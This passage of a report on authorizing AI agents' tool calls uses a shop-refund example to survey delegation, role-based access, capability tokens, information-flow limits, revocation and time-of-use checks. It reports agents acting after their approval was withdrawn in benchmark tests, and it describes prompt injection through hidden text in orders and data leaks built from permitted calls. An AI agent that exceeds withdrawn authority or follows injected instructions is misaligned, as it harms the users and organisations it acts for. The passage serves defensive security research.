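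Zhou and Zhang describe two systems that try to avoid asking the user for approval. Prudentia gives the agent the restrictions while it plans, so that it can choose steps that don't need approval. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and passes only the calls they don't resolve to an assistant, which can consult the user.

### What has reached products

Shi and colleagues wrote add-ons that connect Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and attack success fell to about 1% in both. Developers can install these add-ons, but they aren't built into either framework. Zhu and colleagues built MiniScope on LangGraph, and Sharma and Grossman built AC4A on AutoGen, both as research prototypes. Google has released CaMeL's code for research. None of this shows that a framework or commercial product includes any of the four systems.

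*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks and also found that they don't authorise each call by default.

Some products have related controls, such as the Cedar rules in Amazon's gateway. Okta's *Fewer tools, fewer tokens* describes limiting which tools an agent can use for a particular user.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto mode in which a separate classifier decides whether each call may run. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, it reduced task completion only slightly, from 92.4% to 89.0%, but its leakage was 30.1%, partly because it checks for destructive or irreversible actions and not for calls that a task doesn't need. When the researchers put the instruction to make a call in the user's own message, Auto mode allowed every call they tried. That is reasonable for a programmer working alone, but a support desk that relied on such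 a check would probably still give the clerk the refund.

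## What would a formal model of an agent's authority need?

A formal model would need to describe who is behind each tool call, what each of them permits, and what has happened since they gave permission. The simplest useful rule allows a call only if the user, the agent, the task grant and the organisation's policy all permit it. That rule stops the clerk's refund and a refund prompted by instructions hidden in an order that a manager wanted summarised. But it blocks some legitimate work and doesn't catch outdated approvals or leaks that take several steps.

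### Describing a tool call

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties behind a tool call in five layers:

1. The human user, whose request starts the work.
2. The operator, meaning the organisation that configures and runs the agent.
3. The main agent, which plans the task.
4. Any sub-agents it uses.
5. The tools and services that carry out the action.

Authority should start with the user and only narrow as it is delegated. The operator can forbid something the user asks for, and can also offer tools that a particular user isn't allowed to use.

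The survey describes each call by seven facts. For Dana's £80 refund, they could be:

| Fact | Dana's refund |
|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Dana, the shop, the support agent, the refund agent |
| Operation | Issue a refund |
| Target | Order 1234 in the payment system |
| Arguments | £80, to the original card |
| Delegated scope | One refund on order 1234, up to £80 |
| Time and session | Three minutes after Dana's request, with no earlier refund in this task |
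| Provenance | Dana's request, the support agent's instructions and the order record |

Surapani and colleagues record the chain of authority and the provenance of information in separate graphs, because a tool belongs in both. For example, an agent needs authority to open an order, and the text it finds there may be hostile. The system has to check both graphs before it grants access, or text from a customer could cause the agent to act with Dana's authority.

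### Seven requirements

From the failures in the literature, Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements. They also rated how far ten families of mechanisms meet each one.

| Requirement | What it means for Dana's refund | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The payment system can trace the call to Dana | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | Her grant states the operation, order, amount and time limit | Substantial |
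| Attenuation | The refund agent never holds more authority than it received | Complete (capabilities) |
| Aggregation bounds | The task limits what the agent can learn by combining records | Partial |
| Temporal validity | The authority ends with the task, or when the shop withdraws it | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | Software outside the model can block the call | Complete (sandboxing) |
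| Tamper-resistant audit | The agent can't alter the record of what it did | Substantial |

"Complete" means only that a mechanism does everything it was designed to do. A sandbox can control every file and network connection the agent uses, but it can't check whether Dana is allowed to refund an order.

The Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens described earlier have the broadest coverage, with "substantial" ratings on five requirements, but they exist only as designs and prototypes. OAuth is in daily use and has a "substantial" rating on two. These ratings are informed judgements by two of the survey's authors rather than measurements. A 2026 industry survey cited by Surapani and colleagues gives some outside support for the gap in attribution, since only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems.

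An organization with one agent and a fixed set of tools doesn't need all seven at once. Surapani and colleagues treat attributability and runtime enforcement as essential in that case, and the others become more urgent as the organization adds sub-agents and outside companies.

### One principal speaking for another

The survey's description of a call is a vocabulary, without rules for working out whether to allow the call. Researchers developed such rules for computer networks decades ago. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, built a logic on one relation:

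A ⇒ B ("A speaks for B") means that if A says something, we can act as if B had said it.

If the shop declares that the support agent speaks for Dana, every request from the agent counts as hers, including a refund request that came from hidden text. This is impersonation, and it gives the agent far too much authority.

The logic has two ways to grant less authority. Dana can adopt a role, written "Dana as order-reader", which has less authority than she does. A principal uses this kind of role to limit its own authority, unlike a role in the NIST model. Dana can also delegate, which creates a new principal, "support-agent for Dana". An access list can give this principal its own entry, with fewer permissions than Dana's.

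To delegate, Dana states that the agent may act for her, and the agent accepts. Lampson and colleagues require both steps because a request from "support-agent for Dana" uses the authority of both Dana and the agent. In their system, a delegation lasts about 30 minutes unless Dana's side renews it. They suggested that another program could renew it for jobs that continue after the user logs out, but they had not worked out the details. The shop's nightly refunds raise the same problem because they run after Dana logs out.

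For machines, Lampson and colleagues let a role stand for a program, identified by a hash of the program's text, so a changed program no longer matches the role. Surapani and colleagues similarly propose tying an agent's credential to its model, system prompt, memory and list of tools. If the agent installed a new tool, the credential would stop working until someone reauthorised it.

Barka and Sandhu's *A Role-Based Delegation Model and Some Extensions* proposes an RBAC model in which a member of a role can authorise another user to join it. Dana could use this to make the support agent a manager for an hour. The shop's ordinary role tables would then cover the agent, and an auditor could see who had added it. But the agent could refund any order during that hour, and if the software checked only the agent's role, the agent could do so on a clerk's behalf. Dana could instead delegate a smaller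 role, such as one that permits a refund on order 1234, but with fifty tasks a day, that would mean creating and deleting fifty roles a day.

### The simplest rule

For a single call, the report's four sources of authority combine like this:

allowed(call) = user permits it **and** agent permits it **and** task grant permits it **and** organisation permits it

"Agent permits it" means that the agent's own permissions cover the call. Each test applies to the same complete call, including the order and the amount. Suppose the finance department caps refunds at £500, and the shop's email agent has no permission to issue refunds:

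| Request | User | Agent | Task grant | Organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks for an £80 refund | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Dana asks the email agent for an £80 refund | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Dana asks for a summary, and hidden text asks for £500 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Dana asks for an £800 refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Dana asks the refund agent for an £80 refund | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Issued |

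Each refusal depends on a different test, so dropping any of the four would let a forbidden refund through. The user test is worth having even though a task grant should never exceed the user's own authority, because the software that writes the grant may simply copy the clerk's request. The user's role can also change after the grant is written.

Different people control the four answers. In Wang and colleagues' system, users can raise a price limit they set themselves, but their approval can't override a business rule. Similarly, Dana can widen her own task grant, but only the finance department can raise the £500 cap.

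The rule also has to survive its translation into credentials and code. Zhou and Zhang state the condition as follows:

effects the software allows ⊆ effects the approved policy allows

The shop breaks this condition if it turns a policy allowing an £80 refund on order 1234 into a token for refunds in general. Checking the condition requires an accurate description of what each tool can do, which someone has to update whenever the tool changes.

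### When a service must know more than its user

Only managers may read the shop's fraud notes. But a clerk needs to know whether an order qualifies for a refund before passing it to a manager, and that depends on the notes. If a fraud-checking service tries to read the notes on the clerk's behalf, the simple rule blocks it because the clerk isn't allowed to read them.

Hardy's compiler had the same need. A rule allowing only writes that the user had permission to make would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics.

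Lampson and colleagues describe a database that combines its own authority with the user's to reach the files in which it stores its data. The fraud service can work in a similar way, with two separate decisions:

1. The clerk's agent asks the service to check order 1234. The simple rule applies, and the clerk's role includes permission to request a check.
2. The service reads the fraud notes. An exception lets it use its own authority in place of the clerk's, but only to read the notes for that order and to return "eligible" or "ask a manager".

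The exception has to cover what the service can return as well as what it can read, because a free-text explanation might quote the notes. Security researchers use the term "declassification" for a permitted release of restricted information. The service should also be ordinary code with a fixed purpose, because a general agent with access to the notes could be prompted to read them for another purpose, much as Tymshare's user got the compiler to misuse its access.

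Even a two-word answer reveals some information. A clerk who checks every order from one customer may work out that the customer is under investigation. No single check is improper, so preventing this requires a rule that takes earlier checks into account.

### When permitted actions combine

The simple rule applies to one call at a time, so it does not stop the agent in the earlier example from emailing a customer's order history to a stranger. If the task involves both reading orders and sending emails, each call passes all four tests.

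A history rule allows or blocks a call based on the agent's earlier calls. For example, the shop could forbid emails to outside addresses once the agent has read a customer record. That would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from writing to customers about their own orders. Surapani and colleagues propose a related rule that requires new authorisation before an agent that has read untrusted content can write anything. At a support desk, almost every task starts with a message from a customer, so staff would have to approve almost every reply.

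An information-flow rule follows the data instead. Suppose each record carries a list of people who may see its contents. Anything the agent writes from several records inherits only the names on every list:

readers(email) = readers(record 1) ∩ readers(record 2) ∩ …

The software sends the email only if the recipient is among the email's permitted readers. If order 1234 lists the staff and customer A as readers, the agent can email customer A about it but not a stranger. If the agent also uses order 5678, which lists the staff and customer B, only staff may receive the result.

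It is hard to tell which records influenced the email. A model mixes everything in its context, so it is safest to assume that every record it has read influenced the email. But then, after handling complaints all morning, the agent could no longer write to anyone outside the shop. Starting each complaint with an empty context avoids this, provided that stored memories also keep their labels.

Zhou and Zhang describe Bounded Agents, a system that tracks a session's history and budgets and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that it makes decisions one at a time. If it checked the read and the email at the same time, neither would be in the history yet, and it could allow both. The history also covers only one session, so an agent could save the order history today and send it tomorrow. GAAP, another system in their survey, therefore records disclosures across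 tasks.

#### Learning a secret from permitted answers

A person can also learn something forbidden from answers they are allowed to have. Suppose the personnel system gives managers salary totals for groups but not individual salaries. Dana asks for the total for five clerks, which is £150,000, then for four of them, which is £122,000. The £28,000 difference is the fifth clerk's salary.

Database researchers have studied such attacks for decades. Agents make them easier because combining sources is part of what they do. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers relationships from someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, although none of those states them. They found no mechanism that limits the total information an agent learns based on what its task requires. The techniques that protect statistical databases, such as adding random noise to answers, don't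 carry over directly, because an agent draws on changing sources and combines them in ordinary language.

Limiting how many records an agent can read per task would be a crude substitute. It would stop an agent from reading ten thousand orders to answer one complaint, but Dana needed only two answers to work out the salary.

### When authority changes after the approval

Suppose Dana approves a refund at 10:00, the shop demotes her at 10:05 and the agent sends the refund at 10:10. If the software records only that a manager approved it, the refund goes through. Checking Dana's role again at 10:10 would catch the demotion, but the shop could still demote her between the check and the payment. To ensure that no refund is issued after she loses the authority, the payment system has to check her authority and issue the refund in one indivisible step.

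The approval can also become wrong without anyone withdrawing it. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that read a file and queued a change for approval. The file had a newer version by the time the change ran, but the approval was still valid, so the agent overwrote the newer version.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls for a check at the moment of effect. At that point, one approval must meet all of these conditions:

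- Nobody has withdrawn it.
- The facts it relied on still hold, such as the contents of the order.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- It covers exactly the action that the service is about to perform.
- The branch of work that produced the request is still active.

The model needs to require that a single approval meet all the conditions. Suppose Dana approves a refund when the order record shows that the whole parcel is missing. The record then changes to show that half of it arrived. Sam, another manager, approves the refund after seeing the new record, then withdraws that approval. Software that checks each condition separately will find one approval that nobody has withdrawn (Dana's) and one that matches the current record (Sam's), but neither approval meets both conditions, so the refund has no valid approval.

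#### How often this goes wrong

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories, all since fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product then did. In one OpenClaw case, the approval screen left out some of the arguments the command ran with. In the other five, something changed after the approval. In one, a user approved running a script, and OpenClaw ran whatever the script contained later. The selection rules excluded other kinds of flaw, so the 17 cases don't show how common these failures are.

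Santos-Grueiro also tested whether models detect a loss of authority on their own. Each task's instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the change was approved and its conditions held. Partway through, the test software withdrew the approval or altered a condition. The table shows how often each agent made the change anyway.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
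|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's own filters refused some of the requests as possible cyber misuse.

The column with no signal is limited evidence about the models, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have revealed the change, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight. Telling the agent about a change works well with the strongest models. Letting the agent check for changes helps only if it does so, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked in 34 of 36 cases while Sonnet checked in 12.

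A separate test used coding tasks in which the owner withdrew permission to publish without notice. When the publishing service checked only that the code was current, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published it in all 12 runs. When the service also checked permission at the time of publishing, it refused every attempt. In 11 of 12 runs, the agents then published to a test site, which their instructions allowed, so a late refusal doesn't have to waste the whole task. The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

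#### When another company issues the refund

Checking and paying in a single indivisible step is hard if the shop stores the roles and an outside company makes the payment. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, in which the shop's approval service checks everything and then issues a single-use permit for that exact refund. The payment company uses up the permit as it pays.

If the permit lasts for τ seconds and each company's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the authority can outlive a demotion by at most:

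τ + 2ε

With a 30-second permit and clocks accurate to one second, that is 32 seconds. With the token lifetimes in the earlier example of company-managed sign-in, Dana could have kept her authority for more than 24 hours. But the payment company has to support such permits. Otherwise, the shop can only check immediately before sending the request and accept a small gap.

Machine-checked proofs show that the design is safe under its assumptions, including that the policy lists every fact that matters and that every refund passes through the check. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a test in which an action succeeded by another route while all the cryptographic checks on the normal route still worked.

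### When delegation branches

Dana allows £80 in refunds for a complaint about two orders. The support agent gives each order to a different refund agent and tells both about the £80 limit. Each agent stays within the limit, but together they refund £160. Attenuation held at every step, since neither agent received more authority than the support agent had. Narrowing each grant is therefore not enough to enforce a limit on the total.

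The support agent could split the limit into £40 each. This needs no coordination, but it fails if the orders call for £60 and £20. The alternative is a shared record, with a rule that covers every branch:

refunds issued + refunds reserved + this refund ≤ £80

Each agent reserves its amount before it calls the payment system. As with the daily limit, checking the total and reserving the money must be a single step.

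Retries complicate the record. If a refund request times out, the payment may or may not have gone through. A service can avoid paying twice by recognising a repeated request's identifier, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may not repeat the same request. It might split an £80 refund into two of £40, which the service would treat as new. The shop should therefore keep the £80 reserved until the payment system confirms what happened to the original request.

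Withdrawing authority is also harder when more than one person has authorised the same agent. Suppose Dana and Sam have both authorised a refund agent, and the shop demotes Dana. Cutting off the agent would interrupt Sam's work. VERA, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. The shop would also need to record whose authority each refund uses. Otherwise, the agent could continue Dana's unfinished tasks under Sam's grant.

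When someone loses their authority, whether to cancel the permissions they gave to others depends on why they lost it. If Dana has moved to another department, the shop may want to honour grants she made properly. *Revocation postulates* notes that if someone has abused their rights, it makes sense to delete the permissions they gave to others as well. A formal model therefore needs more than one kind of revocation.

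The shop can't undo everything an agent does. It can stop the agent from reading more records, but it can't recall an email the agent has sent. Once the agent has submitted a refund, only the payment company can cancel it.

### Why no procedure can find every leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can determine, for every possible set of access rules, whether, for example, a clerk's agent could ever obtain the right to issue refunds.

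Their model is a table with a row for each principal and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the principal has over the object. Commands change the table if certain rights are already in it. For example, this command would let an agent create a sub-agent and give it a tool:

```
command add_subagent(parent, child, tool)
  if "use" is in (parent, tool)
  then create subject child
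       enter "use" into (child, tool)
end
```

A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell where it wasn't before. Many commands are meant to share rights, so a leak isn't always bad. A system is unsafe when it leaks a right that the right's owner meant to contain.

The proof shows that such a table can imitate any computer program:

1. Represent the program as a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.
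2. Let each principal in the table stand for one square of the tape, and let rights stand for the symbols and for the machine's current state.
3. Write one or two commands for each of the machine's moves. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new principal.
4. Let one particular right stand for the machine's final state. That right leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

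No procedure can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state. A procedure that found all leaks could decide this, so it can't exist.

The result is easy to overstate. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) points out that the construction was deliberately artificial. Harrison and colleagues stressed that researchers can still prove particular systems safe and can look for restricted kinds of system in which a procedure can always decide safety. Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, but both concern other results, and the main proof still holds.

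| Kind of system | Can a procedure always decide whether a right leaks? |
|---|---|
| Any commands | No |
| Each command makes only one change | Yes, but it is probably slow when the commands can vary |
| No command creates principals or objects | Yes, but it is probably very slow |
| A more restricted system studied by Lipton and Snyder | Yes, in time proportional to its size |

The last row comes from *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013). Even for unrestricted systems, a program that keeps trying sequences of commands will eventually find a leak if there is one, but the search may never end if there isn't. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes methods that first try the sequences most likely to reveal a leak.

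Agents that create sub-agents and pass on rights fall outside the two middle rows, because a command like the one above creates a principal and also makes a second change. Some of these systems can still be analysed. If each sub-agent receives only part of its parent's authority and has no other source of authority, a short argument covers any number of generations. For example, if the clerk can't issue refunds, neither can the clerk's agent, its sub-agents or any sub-agents they create. Attenuation is valuable partly because it makes this proof easy. A single exception, such as a sub-agent that also accepts authority from a manager's agent, invalidates the argument and needs its own analysis.

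RBAC avoids most of the problem when only administrators can change the role tables. The shop can find out who may issue refunds today by looking up which roles include refunds and who holds those roles. Managers and auditors can both read the answer, which remains a strong reason to use roles even though other models can express more. However, the answer is accurate only if the system enforces the roles, and a shared service account makes it wrong.

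### Are roles too coarse for agents?

Critics say RBAC suits agents badly. Oso's *Best Practices of Authorizing AI Agents* (2025) argues that nobody can predict an agent's role until the agent has worked out what it needs to do. A role that covered every possibility would violate least privilege. Oso sells authorisation software, but its product supports roles as well as the alternatives, so it has no obvious reason to disparage roles.

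Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that the permissions of a "support assistant" role should vary with the user, the customer, the state of the complaint and the sensitivity of the data, but a role contains none of this information. They rate the family of mechanisms that includes roles, attributes and written policies as substantially supporting runtime enforcement, partly supporting explicit delegation and not supporting the other five requirements.

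These objections are sound if the role belongs to the agent and is the only control. They are much weaker if the role belongs to the user. A company can't know at the start whether a complaint will need a refund, but it does know that the clerk handling it isn't a manager. Oso itself says that an agent should never exceed the limits of the person using it, and a role is a simple way to state those limits.

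The agent can also plan within such a limit. Zhou and Zhang suggest that an agent should look for a plan that meets two conditions: it does the job well enough, and

permissions the plan needs ⊆ permissions the current grant allows

An agent working in a clerk's session might settle a complaint by emailing an apology, which the clerk's role allows. If the complaint requires a refund, the agent can pass the case to a manager. Whoever defines the role doesn't need to anticipate every plan, because the role rules out some plans before the agent chooses one. Setting limits before the agent plans is also better than working out the smallest set of permissions for a plan it has already made. The agent may need every permission it requests for a plan that sends customer data to an outside analysis service, even though another plan could do the same job inside the shop.

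A role sets an upper limit on what an agent can do, so a narrower role gives more protection. If the shop has forty tools and the clerk role allows ten, an agent in that role cannot use the other thirty, however badly the task grant is written. If the manager role allows all forty, it rules out nothing, and Dana's protection against hidden instructions depends entirely on the grant and the organisation's policy. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend combining roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the circumstances of a call, capabilities for passing on narrower authority and information-flow rules for data. Each extra layer makes it harder for the shop to see who can issue refunds, and roles were attractive mainly because they made this easy to see.
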